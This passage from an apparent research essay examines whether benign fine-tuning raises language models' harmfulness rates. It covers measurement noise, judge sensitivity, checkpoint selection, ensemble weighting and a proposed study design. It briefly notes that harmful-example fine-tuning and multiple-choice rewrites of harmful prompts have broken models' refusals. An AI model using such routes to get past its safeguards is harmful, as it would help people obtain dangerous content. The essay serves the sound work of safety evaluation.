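| Training data | Llama-1B (started at 9.39) | Llama-8B (5.11) | Qwen-4B (27.01) | Qwen-8B (6.80) | Mean change |
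|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.23 (+1.84) | 6.93 (+1.82) | 8.46 (−18.55) | 7.03 (+0.23) | −3.7 |
| Science10k | 10.76 (+1.37) | 3.62 (−1.49) | 14.15 (−12.86) | 5.71 (−1.09) | −3.5 |
| ARC | 10.65 (+1.26) | 6.51 (+1.40) | 48.74 (+21.73) | 35.76 (+28.96) | +13.3 |
| BoolQ | 17.14 (+7.75) | 7.78 (+2.67) | 5.18 (−21.83) | 7.10 (+0.30) | −2.8 |
| Mean change | +3.1 | +1.1 | −7.9 | +7.1 | +0.8 |

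Harmfulness rose in 11 of the 16 fine-tunes, and the average across all 16 rose by 0.84 points. Leaving out one dataset or one starting model changes these results considerably.

| Fine-tunes counted | More harmful than before | Mean change in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 11 of 16 (69%) | +0.84 |
| Without ARC | 7 of 12 (58%) | −3.32 |
| Without Qwen-4B | 10 of 12 (83%) | +3.75 |
| Qwen-4B only | 1 of 4 (25%) | −7.88 |
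| Without ARC and without Qwen-4B | 7 of 9 (78%) | +1.49 |

Without ARC, most fine-tunes are still more harmful than their starting models, but the average change is an improvement of more than three points because three large improvements in Qwen-4B outweigh seven mostly small deteriorations. A researcher who left out Qwen-4B would have reported that five in six benign fine-tunes do harm, while one who studied only Qwen-4B would have concluded that benign fine-tuning usually makes a model safer.

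The disagreement remains with ratios instead of differences. On a geometric average, the harmfulness rate rose by about 2% of its starting value across all 16 fine-tunes, but fell by about 17% with ARC excluded.

### Small changes and sampling error

Many of the 11 increases are tiny. Qwen-8B's changes after GSM8K and BoolQ amount to about four to six responses out of 1,840. The ratio of harmful to beneficial fine-tunes therefore depends on how large a change must be to count.

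| Smallest change counted | More harmful | Less harmful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 point | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 points | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 points | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Increases are more than twice as common as decreases when changes of any size count. With a minimum change of two points, increases and decreases are almost equally common, and most fine-tunes count as unchanged.

Two points is a reasonable threshold for this test. If a model gives a harmful response with probability p to each of n prompts, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin of error for a difference between two such rates is about twice the combined standard error. For the nine changes below two points, this margin ranges from 1.3 to 2.0 points. Of these nine, only Llama-8B's increase after GSM8K and its decrease after Science10k exceed their margins. Counting those two as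 real would give five increases, four decreases and seven changes too small to tell from zero.

This calculation treats the two tests as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would usually be more precise. An increase of four harmful responses is hard to dismiss if only four answers changed, all for the worse, but it means little if 64 got worse and 60 got better. Both cases would produce the same published totals.

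Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 harmful prompts on each of four open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting for how random the output is). A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 attempts. Even at temperature zero, where the output should not vary, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label.

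Some of that variation comes from the judge. For 154 prompts, one of the Qwen models produced five identical responses at temperature zero, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. Merging the "partial help" label with either refusal or compliance reduced the average share of prompts with changing labels from 25% to between 11% and 18%, so part of the instability is in the boundaries between labels.

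Adding up the responses cancels much of this variation, but not all of it. Suppose two tests of the same model disagree on 5% of 1,840 prompts, or 92, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of √92, or 9.6 responses, which is 0.5 percentage points. A change of 0.23 or 0.30 points is well within one standard deviation. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated tests of a fine-tuned model generally varied more than repeated tests of its starting model, so an estimate of the noise from the starting model alone may be too low.

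A larger set of prompts would reduce these errors but would not make the 16 fine-tunes representative of others. If the 16 were independent random draws from some ensemble, the 95% interval for the share of harmful fine-tunes in that ensemble would run from 41% to 89%, and the interval for the mean change would run from about −6 to +7.5 points. The real uncertainty is greater because the 16 results involve only four starting models and four datasets. Seeds also add variation, and each result comes from a single checkpoint.

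### Room to improve

Qwen-4B's harmfulness rate started at 27%, so it could fall by up to 27 points. The other three models started between 5% and 9%, so their rates could fall by at most 9 points. In general, a model with a harmfulness rate of H% can improve by at most H points and deteriorate by up to 100 − H. This resembles the effect of distance in Fisher's model, where badly adapted organisms have more to gain from a mutation.

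After training on GSM8K, Science10k or BoolQ, all four models ended between 3.6% and 17.1%, including Qwen-4B. One simple description is that fine-tuning moves every model towards a similar rate c, so the change is about

c − H

which is positive for models that start below c and negative for those that start above it. The 12 fine-tunes without ARC ended at 8.8% on average. Taking that as c predicts a fall of 18.3 points for Qwen-4B, close to the 17.7 points it actually fell on average. For the other three models the rule is poor. It predicts a slight fall for Llama-1B, whose rate rose by 3.7 points. The starting rate therefore accounts for the very large improvements but not for the sign of the small changes.

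*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* shows the limit at the other end of the scale most clearly. Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models for healthcare, law and finance. The next table shows how often each model failed to refuse 200 harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the change in percentage points after fine-tuning on unaltered data from each field, averaged over three seeds.

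| Starting model | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5% | +10.3 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5% | +4.8 | +1.7 | +2.7 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 100% | −3.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The harmful share is 100% for Gemma and Llama and 0% for TinyLlama. TinyLlama refused nothing before fine-tuning, so no training could make it worse on this measure, and even a single refusal counts as an improvement. These fine-tunes did not make it safe, since it still answered at least 97% of the requests.

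Paramkusham also trained an adapter, intended as safety training, on 10,000 preferred responses from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. On its own, the adapter lowered TinyLlama's rate from 100% to 88% but raised Gemma's from 1.5% to 24.5%. Most of the preferred responses are helpful answers rather than refusals. They were still more cautious than TinyLlama, but apparently less cautious than Gemma.

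A low starting rate does not by itself determine whether fine-tuning raises or lowers the rate. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small chat models on the same 1,000 harmless questions and answers in each of nine languages. Including repeats with other seeds and settings, they tested 357 models. Fine-tuning greatly increased how often Gemma-3-1B complied with harmful requests in every training language except Irish. It made Qwen3-0.6B comply less often in every language except Chinese. The Qwen model also complied less often with harmless requests after training, so its apparent improvement may reflect general damage.

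How much an ensemble of fine-tunes can improve depends on which starting models people use. Nakao and Takemoto found that, across the 45 open models in the robot experiment, larger and newer models violated medical ethics less often. All else being equal, fine-tunes of older and smaller models would therefore have more room to improve than fine-tunes of recent, large ones.

The starting rate, and therefore how much a model can improve, also depends on the test. Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses 6.8% of the time on the 1,840 prompts and 12.1% of the time on the benchmark from *SafetyFlow* (2025), where its rates for different kinds of harm ranged from 6.9% to 20.2%.

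### One-letter answers

ARC accounts for the two largest increases, in Qwen-4B and Qwen-8B. Its training answers are single letters, such as "C" for the third option. Models that had learned this format also gave one-letter or otherwise incoherent answers to the safety prompts. BoolQ had a similar effect. After training on it, a Llama-8B model replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder.

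Llama Guard judged many single-letter answers from a Qwen-4B model trained on ARC to be unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a crime. This was probably because the answers looked nothing like the conversations Llama Guard was trained on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the responses' perplexity (how unlikely they were under GPT-2, an older language model) and found that the harmfulness rate tended to rise with it. They concluded that Llama Guard was misclassifying incompetent responses as unsafe.

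Treating these answers differently could change the overall result. In the extreme case where none of the responses from the two Qwen models trained on ARC was really harmful, their rates would be zero, and their changes would be −27.0 and −6.8 points instead of +21.7 and +29.0. Harmfulness would then have risen in 9 of the 16 fine-tunes, with a mean change of −4.4 points. The true changes for these two models lie somewhere between these extremes, since some of their responses may have been coherent and harmful.

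Some evidence suggests that the increases are mostly an artefact. SafeLoRA adjusts an adapter after training if its updates stray too far from the direction of earlier alignment training, and it reduced the incoherence on ARC. The most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen-4B was only one point less accurate than the ordinary adapter, but its harmfulness rate was 5.8% rather than 48.7%. Qwen-8B's rate fell from 35.8% to 18.6%, which is still well above its starting rate. SafeLoRA is also meant to protect refusals, so the lower rates could reflect restored coherence, restored safety or both.

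Counting one-letter answers as safe would also be misleading, because a model that answers "C" to everything hasn't learned to recognize harmful requests. Recording incoherent answers as a separate outcome avoids choosing between the two labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, and suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the new task, such as multiple-choice questions about harmful acts for a model trained on ARC. They cite other research in which such questions got around models' refusals, so the rewritten test might reveal real harm that the original one misses.

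### Choosing the most accurate checkpoint

Each of the 16 fine-tunes is the most accurate of the 20 checkpoints for its combination of model and dataset, out of 320 checkpoints in total. Picking the most accurate one imitates what a sensible user would do and prevents researchers from choosing the settings that suit their argument. It also tends to favour later and safer checkpoints, because harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy was usually highest after the last pass. If users stopped after one pass, perhaps to save money, the ensemble would probably contain more harmful models.

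Checkpoint selection can also be close to random. The ARC test has 389 questions, so an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of 1.7 points, and small differences in accuracy between checkpoints are mostly luck. Harmfulness varied widely between the Qwen checkpoints trained on ARC, so the figures of 48.7% and 35.8% may depend on which of several equally good checkpoints happened to answer a few more science questions correctly.

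The paper's SafeLoRA results give a direct measure of how much selection matters, because they include two choices from the same set of checkpoints.

| Checkpoint chosen for each model and dataset | More harmful than the starting model |
|---|---|
| Most accurate with SafeLoRA | 7 of 16 |
| Least harmful with SafeLoRA | 3 of 16 |

Changing only the rule for choosing a checkpoint reduces the harmful share from 44% to 19%. Part of the difference comes from the winner's curse, since the lowest of 20 noisy measurements is likely to be lower than that model's true rate. A user who selects for safety would therefore see a smaller gain in a new test.

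### Prompts and languages

Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers a model's harmfulness rate can also depend on which harmful prompts the model receives. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues separated the four prompt lists, Llama-8B's harmfulness rate on SORRY-Bench had fallen well below its starting level by the end of training on GSM8K, but its rate on the BeaverTails prompts with harmful intent had risen. Both results come from the same fine-tuned models and the same judge.

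A combined score averages over such disagreements, weighting each list by its number of prompts. If harmfulness fell by 4 points on a list of 440 prompts and rose by 2 points on a list of 500 (invented changes), it would fall by 0.8 points on the combined list. With only 100 prompts from the first list, it would rise by 1 point instead. The BeaverTails lists supply 65% of the 1,840 prompts, which reflects how many suitable prompts were available rather than how often users make such requests.

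The benchmarks sometimes agree. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of guard models (models trained to detect harmful content), training on Alpaca raised the overall harmfulness rate from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rate rose on all four benchmarks, from 3.2 points on HarmBench to 13.0 points on AdvBench, so the choice of prompts affected the size of the increase but not its direction. This kind of agreement can't rule out a faulty judge if the same judge scores every benchmark.

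Hawkins and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning raises or lowers compliance can also depend on the language of the test. They translated the SORRY-Bench prompts, had native speakers check them, and tested each fine-tune both in English and in the language of its training data. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more harmful requests in English after training in any of the nine languages. In the training language, compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. After training in languages other than English, Gemma-3-4B generally complied less often in English, but its compliance in the training language rose sharply, to four times its previous level in Portuguese.

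Testing Gemma-3-4B only in English would therefore make most of these fine-tunes look like improvements. Translation may explain some of the difference, because the researchers translated the non-English responses back into English before judging them. They expected translation to have little effect on a simple judgment of whether a response complies.

### Judges and their instructions

Harmfulness and compliance measure different things. In models trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, and that the two agreed better in larger models. In Llama-1B they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose overall. Whether further training made that model safer therefore depends on which measure is used.

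Neither measure captures how bad a response is. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of responses that complied with requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning on Dolly increased the average and maximum toxicity in Mistral but changed the average much less in Llama, even though Llama's compliance rate had risen. Two fine-tunes that increase compliance equally can therefore produce responses that differ in how harmful they are.

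Even one judge model can give very different rates if its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had it judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. All versions used the same definition of harm, but DeepSeek V3's harmfulness rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing could shift that rate by 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points.

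In Zhang's results, changing the wording shifted different models' rates by different amounts. Depending on the wording, GLM-5's rate was anywhere from 1.8 points below Claude Sonnet's to 7.2 points above it. An alignment effect is a difference between two rates, so a wording shift cancels out of it only if both rates move by the same amount. More of the shift should cancel between a fine-tune and its starting model, because they usually write more alike than two unrelated models do. That is less likely if training changes the style of the answers, as ARC did.

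*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used a Llama model and a Qwen model to judge responses from 21 open models. The two judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.36. On one set of toxic prompts, the Llama judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the Qwen judge put it at 1.12%. Most disagreements involved answers with partial warnings or indirect help, and benign fine-tuning may well make such answers more common.

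Agreement between judges also varies with the family of the model that produced the responses. *Beyond Creed* (2026), a study of safety training with small datasets, used two judges for HarmBench responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for Llama, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.58 for Qwen. Five of the seven changes larger than two points among the 16 fine-tunes are in Qwen models, so a second judge would be particularly useful for them.

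Simple rules can produce larger errors than judge models. Paramkusham counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but". At first the program recognized only straight apostrophes. After training on legal texts, Llama-3.2-1B often refused with curly ones, so the program missed those refusals and recorded a harmfulness rate of 70.2%. Treating both kinds of apostrophe alike reduced this rate to 10.2% and the rate before training from 13.0% to 8.5%, so the measured increase fell from 57.2 percentage points to 1.7. The paper's first version had reported the larger increase as a collapse in safety.

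### The range a mixture allows

All the reversals among the 16 fine-tunes follow from a general property of averages. Divide an ensemble into groups, or strata, such as one for each training dataset. Let πⱼ be the probability that a fine-tune belongs to group j and pⱼ the harmful share within that group. The overall harmful share is

P = Σ πⱼpⱼ

Because the weights are probabilities that add up to 1, P can take any value from the smallest pⱼ to the largest, but none outside that range. Among the 16 fine-tunes, the share that became more harmful is 25% for Science10k, 75% for both GSM8K and BoolQ, and 100% for ARC. With the four models weighted equally, reweighting the datasets can therefore produce any overall share from 25% to 100%. For example, putting half the weight on Science10k and half on GSM8K gives 50%.

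Grouping by starting model happens to give the same range, from 25% for Qwen-4B to 100% for Llama-1B. Allowing a separate weight for each combination of model and dataset widens the range to 0–100%, because each fine-tune either became more harmful or did not.

The mean change obeys the same rule. Depending on the weights, it can lie anywhere from −3.7 to +13.3 points by dataset, or from −7.9 to +7.1 points by model. ARC's weight determines the sign if the other three datasets share the rest equally:

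| Weight of ARC | Harmful share | Mean change in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | −3.3 |
| 10% | 63% | −1.7 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 69% | +0.8 |
| 50% | 79% | +5.0 |

The original experiment gives ARC a weight of 25%, just above the weight at which the average change turns from an improvement into a deterioration. Nothing about how people use language models suggests that a quarter of fine-tunes train on one-letter answers. Similarly, the average change would be zero if Qwen-4B had a weight of about 32% instead of 25%.

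Partial knowledge of the weights narrows the range. If group j has a probability of at least ℓⱼ, and L is the sum of these minimums, the harmful share must lie between

Σ ℓⱼpⱼ + (1 − L)·min pⱼ and Σ ℓⱼpⱼ + (1 − L)·max pⱼ

Knowing the weights of common groups is useful even when the weights of rare ones are uncertain. If at least half of all fine-tunes resembled the GSM8K group, for instance, the harmful share would be between 50% and 87.5%, whatever the rest were like.

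These limits treat the harmful share within each group as known, but each share comes from only four fine-tunes. If those were independent draws, one harmful result in four would be compatible with a true share from about 1% to 81%, and four in four with 40% to 100%. The limits also apply only to the groups in the experiment. A dataset of customer-service chats or medical notes could have a lower harmful share than Science10k.

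The mix within each group must also stay fixed. Science10k's 25% is calculated as if people fine-tuned all four models equally often. For users who train only Llama-1B, the share is 100% on all four datasets, so reweighting the datasets cannot lower it.

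## Whether any ensemble is neutral, and how to choose one

The harmful share among the sixteen fine-tunes depends on how one weights the datasets and models. An ensemble that favoured no dataset, model or recipe would spare researchers the choice of weights, but there are reasons to doubt that one exists. A harmful share is undefined until the possible changes are assigned probabilities. Treating all possibilities equally does not settle those probabilities, because they depend on how one describes the possibilities, and no description of model changes seems more justified than the others.

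The two points about descriptions are the ones open to dispute, and they go back to a puzzle about circles.

### Random chords

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. It is longer than the triangle's side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

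| What is uniformly random | Reasoning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The two endpoints, along the circumference | If one endpoint is at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the opposite third of the circumference | 1/3 |
| The midpoint's distance from the centre | Half of the possible distances are short enough | 1/2 |
| The midpoint's position, over the circle's area | A circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

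Each row follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no known reason to favour one. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, quotes Bertrand's verdict that none of the answers is false, none is correct, and the question is badly posed.

For changes to a model's weights, the gap between such answers can be far wider. Suppose an update to N weights can have any length up to L and harms the model exactly when it is longer than L/2. If all lengths are equally likely, the harmful share is one half. If all points within distance L of the starting weights are equally likely, the share is

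1 − (1/2)ᴺ

because halving the radius of an N-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2ᴺ. With two weights the share is 75%, and with only 20 it is above 99.9999%. Both calculations treat all possibilities equally, and both concern the same updates.

Defining a new quantity can change what the principle of indifference implies about an existing one. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2025) states the principle formally and applies it to an unknown number c between 0 and 1. With only c defined, the principle does not restrict its distribution. If we also define d = 1 − c, the distribution must be symmetric about 1/2. If we instead define d by a formula that swaps the interval from 0 to 1/3 with the interval from 1/3 to 1, c must have a probability of 1/2 of being below 1/3. Swanson explains that adding d changes the problem because the formal theory no longer distinguishes c from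 d.

### Choosing by symmetry

Jaynes, a physicist, argued that Bertrand's problem has a single correct answer. He pictured someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't give the circle's size or position, so he required an answer that stays the same when either changes. The size requirement implies that a chord's midpoint lies within distance r of the centre with probability (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is some positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q, which could be anything between 0 and 1. The position requirement implies that q is 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chords from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution.

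Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replied that the same symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers, because their mathematical form depends on how one selects the chord. He stood a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. The chord starts at the foot of the stick, so a second circle can share that starting point only if it also passes through the foot. Indifference to moves between such circles gives a probability of 1/3. The stick fell across the circle 363 times and marked a long chord 123 times, or 33.9%, which is about six standard errors below 1/2.

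Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, still argue that the problem has a unique solution if one states it unambiguously and applies indifference at the step where the randomization happens. That step is a computer's draw of random numbers for a noisy copy of a model, but for a fine-tune it is mostly a person's choice of data and settings, and people are not indifferent between those.

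Jaynes expected symmetry in real frequencies because a person tossing straws lacks the skill to produce one pattern on one circle and a different pattern on the next. This reason fails for fine-tunes too, because someone who fine-tunes a model on clinical questions has that kind of control and uses it.

Jaynes also described a problem that he did not see how to solve by symmetry. A mixture of wine and water is known to be at least half wine, and the problem is to find the probability that it is at least three quarters wine. If all proportions of wine are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If all ratios of water to wine are equally likely, it is 1/3. Jaynes suggested that the problem leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all the symmetries it implies. "A random change to a model" leaves even more open, including the model and the kind, size and purpose of the change.

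A more modest proposal is to require only that an ensemble respect the exact symmetries of neural networks, which are changes to the weights that leave a network's function unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. One example is in attention, the component a language model uses to relate words to each other. In its standard form, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, as in a low-rank adapter. If the matrices are 64 columns wide, the pairs with the same product form a family with 4,096 free numbers.

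An ensemble respects such a symmetry if all equivalent versions of a model have the same distribution of behaviour after the change. Equal noise on every weight fails this test, as the example of the weights 10 and 0.1 showed, but many other ensembles pass it. For two weights that matter only through their product, one could add a random number to the product or multiply it by a random factor, with any distribution for either. If some values of the product improve the model and others harm it, the harmful share can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which of these ensembles one chooses. Swanson similarly proves that the formal principle for chords, which requires only that rotating the circle make no difference, is consistent with every probability from 0 to 1.

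There is also a symmetry argument for Gaussian noise. If the draws for different weights are independent and no direction in weight space is more likely than another, the distribution must be normal, and only σ remains to choose. James Clerk Maxwell used this reasoning for the velocities of gas molecules, and Jaynes cites his success as evidence that indifference can give correct predictions. The reasoning works for gases because the laws of physics are the same in every direction. But rotating a model's weight vector usually produces a useless model, so directions in weight space are not interchangeable in the same way.

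Nobody has a complete list of network symmetries to impose. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that some exist only for particular weights. For instance, if a unit never becomes active, its outgoing weights can change freely. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) presents a method that searches for symmetries automatically, including in parts of pretrained language models.

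One could avoid the list by measuring a change by its effect on the model's output. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain that distances in weight space depend on a metric, a rule for the length of a small change. Researchers often assume the ordinary metric without stating it. If they state it and convert it correctly when they change the coordinates for the weights, their results don't depend on those coordinates. But this works for any metric, so it doesn't tell them which to use.

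The Fisher metric is a natural candidate because it measures how much a small change to the weights alters the model's output probabilities. But it depends on which texts one averages over, so medical questions and burglary requests give different metrics. Kristiadi and colleagues also point out that it assigns some changes a length of zero in networks with more weights than necessary. Such a change has no immediate effect on the answers to the chosen texts, but it might affect the answers to others.

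Symmetry can therefore rule out flawed ensembles of model changes, such as those that depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write down the weights, but it is not enough to choose among the many that remain.

### Real frequencies and the reference class problem

Published derivatives can be counted, so a researcher who samples from them can use real frequencies instead of the principle of indifference. This works well for questions about that population. Applying the result to a particular fine-tune raises the reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed in 1949. Every case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them.

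The Llama-1B model trained on Science10k is one of the sixteen fine-tunes, 69% of which became more harmful. It is also one of four fine-tunes of Llama-1B, all of which became more harmful, and one of four fine-tunes on Science10k, only one of which did. Before the test, someone could have put its probability of becoming more harmful at 69%, 100% or 25%, each based on a real frequency. The narrowest class contains only this fine-tune, so its frequency is unknown until someone tests it.

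A reference class would be beyond dispute if the frequency stayed the same however the class was divided. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that finite data cannot verify this for every possible division. Fine-tunes already fail the condition, because the harmful share varies with the starting model, the dataset and the learning rate.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability that offer real guidance, not only those that define probability as frequency. He proposed treating every probability as conditional. The harmful share given Llama-1B and the harmful share given Science10k can then both be correct, because they answer different questions. Hájek conceded that this leaves open which conditional probability should guide a decision.

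Real frequencies are also unavailable when they would be most useful, because a newly released model has no derivatives yet. A forecaster must instead use frequencies from older models and decide which of those models are similar enough. A census can therefore replace arbitrary probabilities with measured ones, but only after the researcher has chosen a population and a unit of counting.

### Results that hold for many ensembles

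Some conclusions need no privileged ensemble because many ensembles lead to them. Poincaré (1912), in *Calcul des probabilités*, observed that a probability generally depends on the assumed distribution, but that some problems have the same answer under any distribution. Roulette is nearly such a problem. Its red and black sectors are narrow and alternate, so a slightly stronger spin changes the colour, and red comes up about as often as black for any smooth distribution of spins.

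Small weight noise behaves similarly. If the score is smooth, about half of the draws are harmful under any noise distribution, normal or not, in which opposite draws are equally likely, so using this result doesn't require justifying a particular distribution. The result does not extend to larger noise or to training data.

For ordinary fine-tunes, only experiments can show whether different ensembles agree. If harm is more common than improvement in every group of fine-tunes, it is also more common overall, however the groups are weighted, but the sixteen fine-tunes do not meet this condition.

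An ensemble can put all its probability on a single exception to a result, so researchers who claim that the result is robust have to name the ensembles they tried. They should choose the ensembles before seeing the results, because otherwise they could leave out the ones where the claim fails.

No ensemble is neutral for every purpose, but some suit a given purpose better than others. For example, someone who wants to know what next year's public models will be like has reason to sample public models rather than random strings of tokens.

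### Matching the ensemble to the question

| Question | Changes to sample | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Is a population of models becoming less aligned through modification? | Derivatives, with each parent weighted by its number of descendants | Mean alignment effect |
| What risk does a particular developer run? | That developer's own datasets and training recipes | Harmful share and frequency of large losses |
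| Does alignment survive corrupted weights? | Weight noise that imitates the corruption | Alignment effect at each noise level |
| Can a developer guarantee a limit on the damage? | Every change in a stated set, or random draws from a stated ensemble | Worst case, or an upper bound on the frequency of large losses |

Forecasting drift in the population's average requires estimating the selection term of the Price equation as well as the mean effect, because the mean effect gives only the transmission term.

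A developer's records of past training runs are usually the best guide to its future runs. Suppose 2% of a company's fine-tunes lose more than 20 points on its safety test, and the company makes 40 fine-tunes a year. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. A study of public derivatives could provide that 2% estimate only if the derivatives' data and recipes resembled the company's. The company's records become less reliable when it changes its starting model or takes on a new kind of customer.

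Weight noise suits questions about physical or numerical damage, but its distribution has to match the damage. Gaussian noise is a reasonable model of many small, independent errors, such as those in experimental chips that store weights as electrical quantities, but a poor one of memory faults, which flip single bits. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶. A researcher should test the effect of such faults by flipping random bits. The simplest way to test the effect of quantization is to quantize the model with the software people use.

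An average is a weak basis for a guarantee. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) shows this for the prompts used to test a single fine-tune, and the same arithmetic applies to a collection of fine-tunes. If no fine-tune improves and the average loss is at most 1 point, the share that loses more than 20 points can still be almost 5%, because 5% of 20 is 1. If improvements can offset losses, the average sets hardly any limit, since half of the fine-tunes could lose 40 points while the other half gained 40.

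Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the frequency of large losses directly. For each safety example, they compare the probability of the safe response before and after fine-tuning. In their main experiments, they allow this probability to fall by more than about a tenth on at most 5% of the examples. Their method calculates each training step as usual and corrects it if it would break the limit. In theory the correction keeps the model within the limit, but in practice violations can occur because the method estimates the limit from small batches. The limit also covers only a fixed collection of safety examples, not every request a user might make. Half of the training data in the main experiments was harmful, so they test protection against attacks more than the side effects of benign training.

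Random draws can also support a bound. If none of n independent fine-tunes loses more than 20 points, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of such losses is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n. Showing that the frequency is below 1% takes 299 fine-tunes without a single large loss. The bound applies only to the ensemble that produced the draws. An attacker does not draw at random, so protection against attackers requires the worst case over a stated set of changes. If the set includes all fine-tunes, the worst case is very bad, since ten harmful examples were enough to break LLaMA2's refusals.

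### A specification that another team could repeat

To make a result repeatable, a study has to state its starting models, filter, weights and measure, along with its sampling frame, distribution of training recipes, threshold for "no change" and set of alternative ensembles. It should publish all of these before training begins.

The table gives an invented design for measuring how often a model becomes more harmful when people train adapters on publicly documented datasets without harmful content. The starting models and the number of harmful prompts match those of Entesari and Fazlyab.

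| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B, each in a stated file version |
| Sampling frame | All low-rank adapters on Hugging Face on 1 December 2026 that name a Llama or Qwen model as parent and an available English text dataset |
| Draw | 120 adapters, chosen with a published random seed; the team trains on the datasets they name, with at most 10,000 examples from each |
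| Filter | By content: exclude a dataset if more than 1% of 500 sampled answers give harmful help, keep refusals, and draw a replacement |
| Recipe distribution | Low-rank adapters with the rank of the drawn adapter; learning rate log-uniform from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴; one, two or three passes with equal probability |
| Weights | Each draw and each starting model counts equally |
| Measure | Harmfulness rate on 700 harmful prompts, with two judges and a separate category for incoherent answers; refusal rate on 300 harmless prompts |
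| No change | A difference of less than 2 points |
| Alternative ensembles | Each distinct dataset counted once; learning rates below 10⁻⁴ only; datasets without refusals only; each starting model alone; the most accurate of four recipes |

The team draws adapters, not datasets, so a dataset's chance of selection is proportional to the number of public adapters that name it. Each draw gets one recipe, which the team applies to all three models, for 360 training runs in total. The team repeats 30 of the draws with a second seed to measure how much results vary by chance, which adds 90 runs. The last alternative ensemble requires three more recipes on the same 30 draws, which adds 270 runs.

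The 2-point threshold comes from the expected noise. If two tests of an unchanged model disagree on 5% of the 700 prompts, two standard deviations of the difference between their results are 1.7 points. The team can check the 5% figure by testing each starting model twice before training.

Because the three models share each draw, it is safest to treat the 120 draws as the independent units when calculating uncertainty. The margin of error for the harmful share is then at most 9 points. If no run of a given model loses more than 20 points, the upper limit on how often that model has such losses is 2.5%.

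Most of the alternative ensembles need no new training. Restricting the learning rate to values below 10⁻⁴, for example, keeps about two thirds of the runs. Reweighting has limits, though. With weights w₁ to wₙ, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

fine-tunes. If one dataset among 120 received half of the total weight, as a very popular one might if downloads determined the weights, the 120 would be worth only about four. An ensemble weighted by downloads therefore needs its own draw. Reweighting also can't reach changes that the original design never produces, such as reinforcement learning or training on private hospital records.

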